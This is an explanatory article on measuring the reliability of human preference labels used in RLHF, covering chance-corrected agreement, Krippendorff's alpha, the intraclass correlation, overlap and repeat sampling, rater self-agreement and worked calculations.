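# Measuring the reliability of human preference labels with Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation

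## What a preference label is and what reliability means

A preference label is one person's choice between two responses to the same prompt. Companies that build language models collect many of these labels to train their models to give answers that people prefer, a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The people who give the labels, called raters, often disagree, even when they follow the same guidelines. Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation (ICC) measure how serious this disagreement is. Each equals 1 when raters agree perfectly and lies near 0 when the labels are unrelated to the responses.

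### From comparisons to a reward model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual procedure, which a team at OpenAI used to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. Contractors then ranked several outputs for each prompt. The team used these rankings to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model so that its responses received higher numbers from the reward model.

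The link between a choice and a number is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores:

P(A preferred to B, given prompt x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the reward, and only the difference between the two rewards matters. Equal rewards give each response a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives the one with the higher reward about an 88% chance. Training adjusts r to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula. The formula has no term for who the rater was or whether another rater would have chosen the other response. If raters would split evenly over a pair but the one who labels it picks A, training treats the pair simply as a win for A. The single reward number therefore combines many influences. Lambert's RLHF lecture, *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, mentions tone,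 format and length alongside helpfulness and honesty, as well as the rater's culture and the interface.

### The forms labels take, and who gives them

The simplest preference label is a binary choice between two responses, A or B. Raters sometimes rank several responses at once instead of comparing one pair at a time. Ouyang and colleagues had each contractor rank between four and nine responses. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so nine responses yield 36 binary labels. These labels are far from independent, and when the team shuffled them into the training data as separate judgements, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. They should not be counted as independent observations in a reliability check either.

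Some interfaces let raters choose a tie. Arena, a public website where visitors compare anonymous models, has offered this option. Others ask how strong the preference is. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, gives a five-point scale from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale with no midpoint that Anthropic used in its early work. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a public dataset from NVIDIA, used a scale from −3 to 3 without zero. Its raters could also declare that neither response was valid, and had to justify each choice in a sentence or two. Anthropic reduced its eight points to a binary signal before training the reward model, which Lambert describes as common practice.

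A graded rating is a score for one response on its own, for instance from 1 to 5. The InstructGPT contractors also rated overall quality from 1 to 7, but as part of evaluating the models. A thumbs up or thumbs down on a chatbot's answer is a graded rating with two grades. Developers mostly train on comparisons and keep ratings as supplementary information. The distinction affects which statistic to use, because the ICC needs ratings that make sense as numbers, whereas alpha also works on categories such as A, B and tie.

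Preference labels come from both hired raters and ordinary chatbot users. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, choosing people who did well on a screening test. The HelpSteer3 dataset used more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions, recruited and managed by two outside vendors. Raters of scientific questions needed a relevant degree, and raters of code needed experience as software engineers. Ordinary users also supply labels when a chatbot shows them two answers and asks which is better. According to Lambert, professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular models, and outsiders know little about how they do it. He writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

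### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the extent to which repeating the labelling would produce the same labels. In *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) call it stability when the same rater repeats the labelling on another day, and reproducibility when a different rater does. They regard reproducibility as the strongest kind of reliability that researchers can feasibly test. If independent raters with the same instructions arrive at the same labels, a buyer of the data can expect that another set of raters would have produced much the same dataset.

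Validity is the extent to which labels measure what they are meant to measure. Reliability is necessary for validity, because when raters contradict each other about a question that has a right answer, some of them must be wrong. But it is not sufficient, because raters can also agree on a wrong answer. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio (2008) give the example of two witnesses who share a prejudice and so agree on a false account of an event.

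If every rater on a project is tired of reading and picks the longer answer, they agree perfectly and alpha equals 1. A second team with the same habit would produce the same labels. But the labels only show which answer is longer, and a reward model trained on them will learn to give longer answers higher scores.

Real raters are nowhere near this extreme. In the preference data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined, chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of under 2%. Such a gap is also hard to interpret, since the longer answer may contain more of what the user needed. To separate these effects, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote responses to increase one feature (padding, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness) while keeping the rest as constant as possible. For each feature,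 they collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs of responses that differed in this way. On average, people slightly disliked the additions (a correlation of −0.12 between the feature and the human choice), while a strong reward model favoured them (+0.36).

The typical human rater, then, is not misled by length, but the example still matters because training can enlarge a small bias that raters share. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier findings that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight skew towards length in the preference data. Attempts to remove the skew have sometimes overcorrected. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that several newer reward models, trained on data curated against verbosity, now penalise it so heavily that they score short wrong answers above long correct ones. Agreement statistics would not have revealed either problem, because a bias that all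 raters share increases their agreement. Detecting such a bias requires a comparison with something outside the labels, such as the rewritten pairs of Bharadwaj and colleagues.

### Why raw agreement misleads

A simple way to measure reliability is to give two raters the same pairs of responses and calculate the share of pairs on which they choose the same response. This share is called the observed agreement. Its weakness is that raters can agree by chance. If two raters each toss a coin for every pair, choosing A on heads and B on tails, four outcomes are equally likely (A and A, A and B, B and A, B and B). The labels match in two of the four, so the raters will agree on half the pairs on average without reading any of the responses.

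The agreement expected by chance varies from task to task. It drops to a third when there is a third option, such as a tie, that careless raters use as often as the other two. It rises when one label dominates. In an example from Artstein and Poesio, 95% of items belong to one category and 5% to another. Two raters who assign labels at random in those proportions will agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of the items, so 90% agreement on such data is slightly worse than chance. Raw percentages from tasks with different options or label shares are therefore not comparable.

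The remedy is to subtract the chance agreement and divide by the most that anyone could have gained over it:

coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance-corrected agreement is 1 when raters agree perfectly, 0 when they agree at the level of chance, and negative when they agree less than that. If two raters agree on 73% of binary choices and chance agreement is 50%, they exceed chance by 0.73 − 0.50 = 0.23 out of a possible 0.50, which gives 0.23 / 0.50 = 0.46. The raters would get the same figure if they settled 46% of the pairs by a shared and dependable judgement and tossed coins for the other 54%. They would match on all of the first group and half of the second, for a total of 46% + 27% = 73%.

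The 73% is realistic. Ouyang and colleagues found that the contractors who labelled their training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group hired to check the results agreed 77.3% of the time. They called these rates "quite high" and compared them with the 73% agreement among researchers in an earlier OpenAI project on summarising text. If chance agreement is 50%, the two InstructGPT figures become 0.45 and 0.55, so about half of the possible agreement beyond chance was missing. Statisticians disagree about how to estimate chance agreement when raters do not use the options equally, and the coefficient depends on that estimate.

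### Where the two statistics come from

Krippendorff's alpha comes from content analysis, the branch of communication research in which trained readers sort newspaper articles, broadcasts and other material into categories. Klaus Krippendorff introduced it in 1970. In the form that Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, gives, it works with disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

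For simple categories, this formula is equivalent to the previous one, because disagreement is 1 minus agreement. Counting disagreements lets some weigh more than others, so a disagreement between "much better" and "slightly better" can count less than one between "A" and "B". Language technology researchers adopted chance-corrected coefficients from content analysis in the 1990s, when they began to worry about how subjective their hand-labelled texts were.

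The ICC has an older and quite different origin. *Estimation of an inter-rater intra-class correlation coefficient that overcomes common assumption violations* traces it to a 1921 paper by the statistician R. A. Fisher on the resemblance between siblings. It belongs to the analysis of variance, a technique that splits the spread in a set of measurements into parts with different causes. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, give its general form:

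ICC = variance of interest / (variance of interest + unwanted variance)

For graded ratings, the variance of interest is the spread in quality between the responses, and the unwanted variance comes from raters and error. If the two variances are equal, the ICC is 0.5. Psychologists adopted the statistic to judge tests and interviewers. Shrout and Fleiss (1979), in *Intraclass Correlations*, set out six versions of it that can give very different results on the same data. Hayes and Krippendorff note that for two raters and numerical scores, alpha equals the original form of the ICC.

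### What both statistics take for granted

Content analysts and psychologists developed these tools for small groups of trained judges with a common task. Four assumptions came along with them.

Raters work independently. Hayes and Krippendorff make this a condition for having reliability data, and Shrout and Fleiss include it in their description of a study. If raters confer or consult a common source, their agreement is evidence only that they did so. Wang and colleagues let their raters check facts on the internet but prohibited the use of language models. This rule is sensible partly because two raters who put the same pair to the same chatbot will tend to agree regardless of the quality of the responses.

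Written guidelines help raters follow the same instructions, but raters can still interpret the same word differently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "helpful", which one rater may read as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as actionable. Each may apply their own interpretation consistently, so asking the same rater again would not reveal the difference. Training by an employer can have a similar effect. In the HelpSteer3 data, raters from one vendor tended to give firm verdicts, while raters from the other tended to choose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suspect that the first vendor had taught its raters, explicitly or implicitly, to be decisive, but they acknowledge that easier prompts could also explain the difference.

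Alpha and the version of the ICC that measures agreement both treat raters as interchangeable. Alpha pools the labels without regard to who gave them, and this ICC treats the raters as a random sample from a larger population. Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on the labels of four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the unseen group's choices 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. Raters within that workforce were therefore fair substitutes for one another. But the workforce was small and had passed a single screening test, so the result doesn't show how a specialist compares with a crowd worker.

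Finally, the ICC assumes that raters have something stable to report. Shrout and Fleiss call this the true score and define it as the mean of many repeated ratings of the same thing; each actual rating is this score plus some error. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that a true score always exists. They cite the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave answers that looked almost random when asked the same political question months apart. These people had no opinion but answered anyway. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, but they see a problem with questions of value such as harmfulness or political neutrality. In their analysis of two datasets of human feedback, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings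 by about 13 points on a 100-point scale.

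## Collecting repeated labels, from several raters and from the same rater

Raters' disagreement can be measured only if at least some pairs have more than one label. Many projects collect a single label per pair, because a second label on an old pair costs as much as a first label on a new one. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) usually did this in OpenAI's summarisation project, described in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, to collect as many comparisons as possible. If every pair has just one label, researchers can't compute alpha, the ICC or even raw agreement without going back to the raters for more labels.

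Stiennon and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing 10–20% of each rater's questions from a shared pool. The items that a project deliberately gives to more than one rater are its overlap sample. Some projects give every item to more than one rater. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a group of 16 labelled each of 5,651 pairs. A sample is enough to measure reliability, provided that it resembles the rest of the data.

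### Building an overlap sample

The pairs should be a random sample of the dataset, because agreement depends heavily on how hard the pairs are to compare. The researchers on the summarising project agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, which were between two summaries from the same model, and about 80% of the time on the easiest, which were between a model's summary and a human one. A team that double-labels only contested pairs will therefore report lower agreement than it would find across the whole dataset.

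In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) compared two filters meant to keep controversial questions away from a company chatbot. The filters disagreed on 1,011 of 7,795 questions. Kraus and Kroll took 50 of these disputed questions and asked 80 people whether each one called for a subjective or value-based answer. Alpha was 0.21. Disputed questions were a sensible choice for deciding between the filters, but the 0.21 describes only questions on which the filters disagreed, about one in eight.

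Choosing the first items in a file is also risky, because a file sorted by topic or source would give an unrepresentative sample. *Aya Model* (2024), on a multilingual language model, collected second labels for the first 100 prompts of a test set, which does no harm if the prompts are in arbitrary order. *TaP* (2025) avoided the issue by drawing 300 prompts at random.

A team can still include extra hard pairs, perhaps to study why raters disagree, if it records each pair's chance of being sampled and weights the results accordingly. Suppose a fifth of the pairs are hard, with 60% agreement, and the rest are easy, with 76%. Agreement over the whole dataset is 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 76 = 72.8%. A sample with equal numbers of both gives 68%, and weighting the two groups by their true shares restores the 72.8%.

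Raters should also be assigned to the overlap sample at random. If the most experienced raters label it, or if the same two raters always share their pairs, the result describes those raters rather than the whole workforce. When raters take tasks from a common queue, the fastest will label most of the overlap sample unless the software prevents it. The overlap pairs should be spread over the whole project, because raters may work differently in their first week than in their tenth.

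The order of the two responses on the screen matters because people may lean towards one position. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a predecessor of the HelpSteer3 data, raters favoured the second response by 5.1 percentage points. What they read last may have impressed them more, or stronger models may have supplied the second response more often. Random shuffling would have ruled out the second explanation. *HREF* (2024), which collected four labels per pair, swapped the responses at random for this reason.

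The software should shuffle the order of the two responses separately for each rater. If two raters always pick the second response and both see the same order, they agree on every pair and look perfectly reliable. With separate shuffles, they agree on about half the pairs, the rate expected by chance. The software must then record which response each rater chose, not just "first" or "second". To measure this position bias, *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) showed people 15 pairs in both orders and counted how often each person's choice followed the position rather than the response.

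Raters should not know which items will serve as a check, or they may take more care over them. They should not see earlier labels either. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for chatbots that remember their users' preferences, hid the original labels and all automated judgements from the people who rechecked the material, and randomised the order of situations and options.

Finally, the team should save every label, with the rater's identity, the order of the responses and the time, before anyone resolves disputes, removes raters or drops ties. Researchers on the summarising project reached about 95% agreement on comparisons they had discussed with each other. But most labels in a training set come from raters working alone, and the 95% figure is little evidence of how reliable those labels are.

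### How many pairs to label twice

An agreement rate from a sample is an estimate. If n pairs each have labels from two raters and the observed agreement is a, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(a(1 − a) / n)

The formula gives the following margins for 73% agreement, the rate in several OpenAI projects. The last column shows the margin on the corresponding coefficient of 0.46. This margin is twice as wide because correcting for 50% chance agreement means dividing by 0.5.

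| Pairs with two labels | Margin on 73% agreement | Margin on a coefficient of 0.46 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±8.7 points | ±0.17 |
| 300 | ±5.0 points | ±0.10 |
| 1,200 | ±2.5 points | ±0.05 |
| 5,000 | ±1.2 points | ±0.02 |

Quadrupling the number of pairs halves the margin of error. The margin depends on the number of pairs and hardly at all on their share of the dataset, so 300 pairs are about as informative for a dataset of 60,000 as for one of 6,000. With 300 pairs, a team can tell that its raters' agreement is well above chance, but not whether their coefficient is 0.40 or 0.50. The table treats chance agreement as known. Confidence intervals for alpha itself require a resampling method.

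In the Aya data, with 100 pairs per language, the original and repeated ratings agreed 57% of the time in Serbian, 65% in French, 67% in Spanish, 71% in English and 77% in Russian. Each figure has a margin of error of 8 to 10 points, so French, Spanish and English are too close to rank. The 20-point gap between Serbian and Russian is probably not due to chance, but it may not reflect a difference between the languages, because the Serbian and Russian raters were comparing Aya with different models.

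A team that wants separate figures for coding, medicine and creative writing needs a large enough sample for each. Comparing two groups takes even larger samples, because the margin of error on a difference is about 1.4 times the margin on either figure. With 300 pairs per group, a gap of less than 7 points may be due to chance. According to Kraus and Kroll, earlier reviews of language technology found that most human evaluations that reported their sample size had used too small a sample.

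Extra labels on the same pair help less than the same number of labels on new pairs. Three labels on one pair give three rater pairings, but these are not independent, because on a binary choice, if two of the pairings disagree, the third must agree. The study with 5,651 triple-labelled pairs reported 71.4% agreement and a chance-corrected coefficient of 0.428, with a 95% interval from 0.412 to 0.444, or ±0.016. Two labels on each of those pairs would have given about ±0.024, and two labels on each of three times as many pairs about ±0.014. Pairs that share a prompt or come from one ranking are also not independent, so the simple formula makes their margin too narrow.

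The formula also accounts only for chance variation in which pairs were sampled. If five people did all the labelling, the result may be precise for those five but a poor estimate for other raters.

### What repeats by the same rater add

Suppose that two raters agree on 73% of pairs. This could happen if every rater would give exactly the same answers next week, but any two of them hold opposite views on 27% of the pairs. It could also happen if all raters lean the same way on every pair but waver, so that each would also contradict their own earlier answers 27% of the time. An overlap sample cannot distinguish these cases, so we also need to show raters some pairs again and measure self-agreement, the share of repeats on which a rater gives the same label as before.

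A little algebra shows how to combine the two kinds of agreement. Let p_i be the probability that rater i picks response A on a certain pair, and p_j the same for rater j. A rater repeats an answer by choosing A twice or B twice, so:

self-agreement of i = p_i² + (1 − p_i)²

Raters i and j agree when both choose A or both choose B:

agreement between i and j = p_i p_j + (1 − p_i)(1 − p_j)

Take the mean of the two raters' self-agreements and subtract the agreement between them. Almost everything cancels, which leaves:

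mean self-agreement − agreement between raters = (p_i − p_j)²

Over many pairs, the gap is the average of this square. If both raters pick A with probability 0.9, each has a self-agreement of 82%, they agree with each other 82% of the time, and the gap is zero. If rater j picks A with probability 0.3 instead, the self-agreements are 82% and 58%, with a mean of 70%. The raters agree only 34% of the time, and the gap is 36 points, or 0.6 squared. (If there are more than two options, such as a tie, the gap is half the sum of the squared differences over all the options.)

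The gap therefore measures how much raters differ from each other, after removing each rater's own inconsistency. A workforce with 80% self-agreement and 73% agreement between raters has a gap of 0.07. The typical difference between two raters' probabilities is the square root of this, about 0.26. Differences in taste, skill and interpretation of the guidelines all contribute to the gap, so the gap alone can't be used to tell why raters differ.

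Because a square cannot be negative, self-agreement should not fall below agreement between raters except through sampling error. This holds only if both figures come from the same raters and the same pairs, so subtracting one project's agreement between raters from another's self-agreement is not useful.

### Memory and delay

The algebra assumes that the second answer is an independent draw with the same probability as the first. A rater who remembers the first answer and repeats it breaks this assumption and inflates self-agreement. If raters would agree with themselves 73% of the time without remembering, but recall and copy their earlier choice on a fifth of the repeats, measured self-agreement is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.73 = 78.4%. If agreement between raters is also 73%, memory alone creates a gap of 5.4 points.

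A longer gap between showings weakens raters' memory of the first showing, but it also gives their standards time to change, which lowers self-agreement. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert reader divided three Sumerian myths into segments and assigned one of seven functions to each, then repeated the work after five weeks to ten months. The reader placed the boundaries in similar places (chance-corrected self-agreement of 0.47 to 0.73 for the three myths) but often changed the labels (0.17 to 0.29), despite having invented the categories. The numbers come from only one reader and do not generalise, but they show that self-agreement after a long delay can reflect changes of interpretation as well as carelessness.

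Ghafouri and colleagues propose a routine that suits ordinary labelling work, in which 5% to 8% of each rater's items are repeats drawn at random. At least 20 other items should separate an item from its repeat, which should preferably appear in another session. They recommend at least 15–20 repeats per rater. In their example, five raters label 2,000 items each at $0.50 per label, so repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a budget of $5,000.

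Twenty repeats per rater can contribute to an average across raters, but they are too few to measure one rater's self-agreement precisely. If a rater's true self-agreement is 80%, the margin on 20 repeats is about 17 points either way. This matters when teams use self-agreement to weight each person's labels. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) asked people to choose suitable actions for a household robot or similar machine. Every participant repeated the same 20 scenarios, drawn at random from 1,800, and the team used each participant's consistency on them as that participant's weight. Using identical scenarios makes the scores comparable, and each scenario yields more than one observation because it offers several actions. Small differences in weight between participants will still partly reflect luck.

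The repeats should come from the overlap sample, so that both kinds of agreement are measured on the same pairs. In a project with 20,000 pairs and 40 raters, second labels on 1,200 random pairs measure agreement between raters to within 2.5 points. If each rater then repeats 20 of their own overlap pairs, the 800 repeats measure average self-agreement to within about 3 points. Together these 2,000 additional labels raise the cost by 10%, and they measure the gap between self-agreement and agreement between raters to within roughly 4 points. A gap of 10 points would therefore be clear evidence that raters differ, while a gap of 3 would be compatible with no real gap.

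### How often people repeat their choices

Few published studies test whether raters agree with their own earlier preference labels. One is *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which examines whether people like chatbot answers that draw on stored facts about them. Participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to their personal details and one without, on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Three days later, ten of them judged the same answers again without seeing their earlier choices.

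They chose the same side again in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). This included 34 of the 46 where they had first rated one answer "much better" (73.9%) and 17 of the 29 where they had first rated it "slightly better" (58.6%). A second verdict of "about the same" counted as a failure to repeat, so some of the other 32% may not be reversals.

Because the sample is small, the 68.0% has a margin of error of about 11 points, which would be wider if some participants were much steadier than others. The 15-point difference between strong and slight preferences has a margin of about 22 points, so the data are consistent with strong preferences being steadier, as one would expect, but don't establish it. The pairs were also not random, because a language model had screened 100 candidates per participant and kept the 15 with the largest differences due to personal information. All participants judged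 answers to their own questions, so the study has no agreement between raters to compare with the 68.0%, and self-agreement is the only reliability that anyone can measure for personalised data of this kind.

Because of this result, the researchers trained and tested their reward model only on the "much better" comparisons. This left 291 pairs out of 821 usable judgements, a large loss of data given that the repeat test could not confirm the difference.

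Self-agreement depends on the labelling task. In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024), one person assigned topics to news articles a second time without seeing the first labels, and alpha between the two rounds was about 0.80. Assigning topics depends less on taste than choosing between two chatbot answers does.

Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026), in *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, had five chemistry experts grade answers to 30 questions on several qualities, with five of the questions repeated. The experts gave the same grade as before 82% of the time. On a chance-corrected scale that gives partial credit for near misses, self-agreement was 0.69 and agreement between experts was 0.59. Self-agreement should be higher, according to the algebra, if experts differ somewhat, but five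 repeated questions are too few to estimate how much they differ. Also, self-agreement was measured on only those five questions, while agreement between experts was measured on all 30, which deliberately included many complex cases.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) shows a sharper contrast between raters' agreement with themselves and with each other. People rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale. When they repeated ratings after a substantial delay, with the responses in reverse order, every repeat fell within one point of the original. Yet alpha between raters was only 0.33 for similarity of meaning and 0.37 for overall similarity, compared with 0.61 for similarity of form. The raters seem to have been individually consistent but to have understood "similar meaning" differently. However, agreement within one point is a lenient test,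 since a rater who used only grades 3 and 4 would pass it without reading the responses.

### Do some labels express no preference at all?

Ghafouri and colleagues take low self-agreement as a sign that some raters, like the people Converse studied, have no opinion to report. They call the resulting labels non-attitudes. They distinguish these from constructed preferences, which a rater forms on the spot from whatever stands out, and from artefacts, such as those caused by misreading the scale. They advise excluding non-attitudes, improving the questions that produce constructed preferences, and fixing the interface or instructions that cause artefacts. Averaging many non-attitudes would give a precise estimate that doesn't measure any real preference.

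Their evidence comes from PRISM, in which people scored chatbot responses on a 100-point scale, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. They acknowledge that comparing two concrete responses can be easier than giving graded ratings like these. They searched both datasets for similar items that the same person had scored at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, 136 of 683 candidates (20%) met this criterion, as did 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms. With a broader pool of candidates, the PRISM figure rises to 55%.

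A person may have good reason to score similar items differently, so similar items don't count as repeats. Of the 136 conflicts in PRISM, only 65 involved the same prompt and the same response, and only 44 of those also involved the same model. In the most striking of the 44, one person saw "Hello" answered with a friendly offer of help on three occasions and scored it 10, 50 and 100.

PluriHarms contains no exact repeats, so the team looked at seven pairs of similar prompts and judged three of the pairs to be the same request in different words. Most people were reasonably consistent on these three pairs. Their two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases and differed by more than 30 points in 16.7%. One person gave 100 to a request for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it.

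The team then sorted the 44 PRISM cases by cause. It classed 25 as non-attitudes (57%), 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a real but unsettled opinion. The 57% figure doesn't measure how common non-attitudes are in PRISM, because the team selected the cases for being inconsistent. The classification also depends on the researchers' judgement of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. The team classed all 18 cases with greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, which follows almost directly from the view that nobody has preferences about greetings.

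The 18.6% figure for reversed verdicts on harm does not come from repeated items. Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much a person's harm ratings varied within a theme such as privacy, relative to a random selection of their ratings. This is a doubtful measure of inconsistency, because someone can rightly rate a harmless question about privacy at 5 and a request to stalk a neighbour at 95.

The simulation behind the result drew five raters at a time. Using only the steadier half of the raters changed the majority verdict on 17 prompts, but using only the less steady half changed it on 11, so some of the changes may come from dropping half the raters, whichever half it is. The 13-point shift in average ratings is the difference between the two halves, with the steadier half judging prompts more harmful. Removing the less steady half would move the overall average by only about half as much.

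Inattention is the simplest rival explanation. A hurried rater may click anywhere on the scale, especially after a greeting that offers nothing to think about. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks, and that it varies with wording and content. The variation with content does not rule out inattention, since attention varies with content too. A project can test for inattention by mixing obvious items among the repeats, as the similarity study did with pairs of identical responses. Raters who handle such items correctly but reverse themselves on real pairs are probably not just careless.

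A more technical reply is that a better statistical model could account for the inconsistency, for example by giving each rater their own error rate. Ghafouri and colleagues object that the errors lean in one direction, because less consistent raters also judged prompts less harmful (a correlation of −0.65). A model could handle that by including a term for each rater's leniency. Their other objection is that a rater who picks A half the time may have no opinion, or may have two defensible ones and switch between them depending on the wording. Repeating the same pair gives p = 0.5 in both cases, so no model can tell them apart without new data in which the wording changes.

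It is also unknown whether any of this harms reward models, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge, and they did not train one on filtered data. The nearest evidence is from Stiennon and colleagues, who found that filtering their labels generally made the reward model less accurate. Low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones, but keeping them was still better than leaving them out, and removing the raters with the poorest agreement did not help. These filters used confidence and agreement with other people, not self-agreement, so the results do not refute the case for removing non-attitudes, but they do suggest that a team should train with and without the suspect labels before discarding them.

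## Computing Krippendorff's alpha for pairwise choices

Alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Both come from counts of the labels in the overlap sample.

### The algorithm on ten pairs

Suppose two or three raters label each of ten pairs of responses, and a coin toss decides which response in each pair is A and which is B. The right-hand columns of the table show what each pair adds to the calculation.

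| Pair | Labels | A with A | A with B or B with A | B with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AAA | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | AAB | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | BBB | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | BB | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | AA | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | AB | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 7 | BBA | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | AAA | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | BB | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 10 | AB | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 13 A, 12 B | 9 | 8 | 8 |

Krippendorff first drops any item with only one label, because there is no other label to compare that label with. All ten pairs have at least two labels, so all 25 labels stay.

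The next step is to match each label with every other label on the same pair. Each match counts in both directions, because it makes no difference which rater comes first. A pair with m labels therefore has m(m − 1) matches. Each match has a weight of 1/(m − 1), so the pair adds m to the total, or one for each label. AAB, for instance, has six matches worth a half each: two of A with A, two of A with B and two of B with A. The sums form a table called the coincidence matrix:

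| | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Total | 13 | 12 | 25 |

The observed disagreement is the share of the matrix that lies off the diagonal:

observed disagreement = (4 + 4) / 25 = 0.32

For the expected disagreement, imagine putting all 25 labels in a bag and drawing two. The chance of drawing an A and then a B is 13/25 × 12/24, and the chance of a B and then an A is the same:

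expected disagreement = 2 × 13 × 12 / (25 × 24) = 0.52

alpha = 1 − 0.32 / 0.52 = 0.385

The raters disagreed about 38% less than random labels would have done.

The observed disagreement is 32%, slightly higher than the share of rater pairings that disagree, which is 30% (six of the 20 pairings in the ten pairs). The figures differ because alpha gives every label the same weight. A pair with three labels therefore counts one and a half times as much as a pair with two, although it has three times as many rater pairings. When all pairs have the same number of labels, the two figures are identical.

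### Missing labels and rotating raters

Alpha pools the labels of all raters, so it doesn't require every rater to see every pair. Hayes and Krippendorff consider this essential in a measure of reliability. Cohen's kappa, by contrast, compares two fixed raters.

This makes alpha suitable for large pools in which the raters change from pair to pair. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) asked 300 crowd workers to judge ten pairs of chatbot responses each, which gave each of 1,000 pairs three labels. A table with a row for every pair and a column for every worker would be 99% empty. The team discarded 1.9% of the judgements because the worker had looked at less than a tenth of the words, which left some pairs with fewer than three labels. The team could still compute alpha from every pair with at least two labels, and it was 0.25.

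Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016) tested this property by simulation in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*. They generated labels with a known reliability and deleted 10%, 25% or 50% of them at random. Even with half the labels deleted, alpha was off by less than 1% on average. Fleiss' K, a related coefficient that needs the same number of labels on every item, was more than 20% too low, because the researchers had to discard every item with a missing label.

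These results apply only when the gaps are random. If raters skip the pairs they find hard, the remaining labels come from easier pairs and alpha is too high. Alpha is also too high when a project asks for a third label only after two raters disagree. Suppose two raters label every pair and disagree on 27% of them, so alpha is about 0.46. A third label turns each disputed pair into AAB or ABB. The pair still adds 2 to the mismatches, but it now adds 3 to the total instead of 2. Observed disagreement falls from 0.27 to (2 × 0.27) / (2 + 0.27) = 0.238, and alpha rises to 0.52, although the raters are no more reliable than before. The solution is to compute alpha only from the labels that the project would have collected whether or not the raters disagreed.

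### Naming responses by system

A team that is comparing two systems, X and Y, may prefer to record which system wrote the chosen response. Suppose that in the ten pairs above, X wrote the response that most raters preferred, and that in the two evenly split pairs each system got one vote. The labels are then XXX, XXY, XXX, XX, XX, XY, XXY, XXX, XX and XY. No rater has changed a choice, but alpha has changed sign:

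| | Names by coin toss | Names by system |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 13 A, 12 B | 21 X, 4 Y |
| Observed disagreement | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Expected disagreement | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Alpha | 0.385 | −0.14 |

The expected disagreement has fallen because, with 21 X labels and four Y labels, two labels drawn at random differ only 28% of the time. Two labels on the same pair differ 32% of the time, so alpha is negative. Same-pair disagreement is higher because the four Y labels fall on four different pairs, whereas random assignment would sometimes put two of them on the same pair.

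With coin-toss names, alpha measures whether raters choose the same response. With system names, it treats X's general superiority as part of chance and measures whether raters agree on the exceptions, the pairs in which Y did better. The ten pairs contain no agreed exceptions. The two alphas would differ even more if every rater had chosen X every time. Coin-toss names would then give an alpha of 1, provided that both names occurred, while system names would give 0/0, which Krippendorff defines as 0 because data without any variation can't show that raters distinguish anything.

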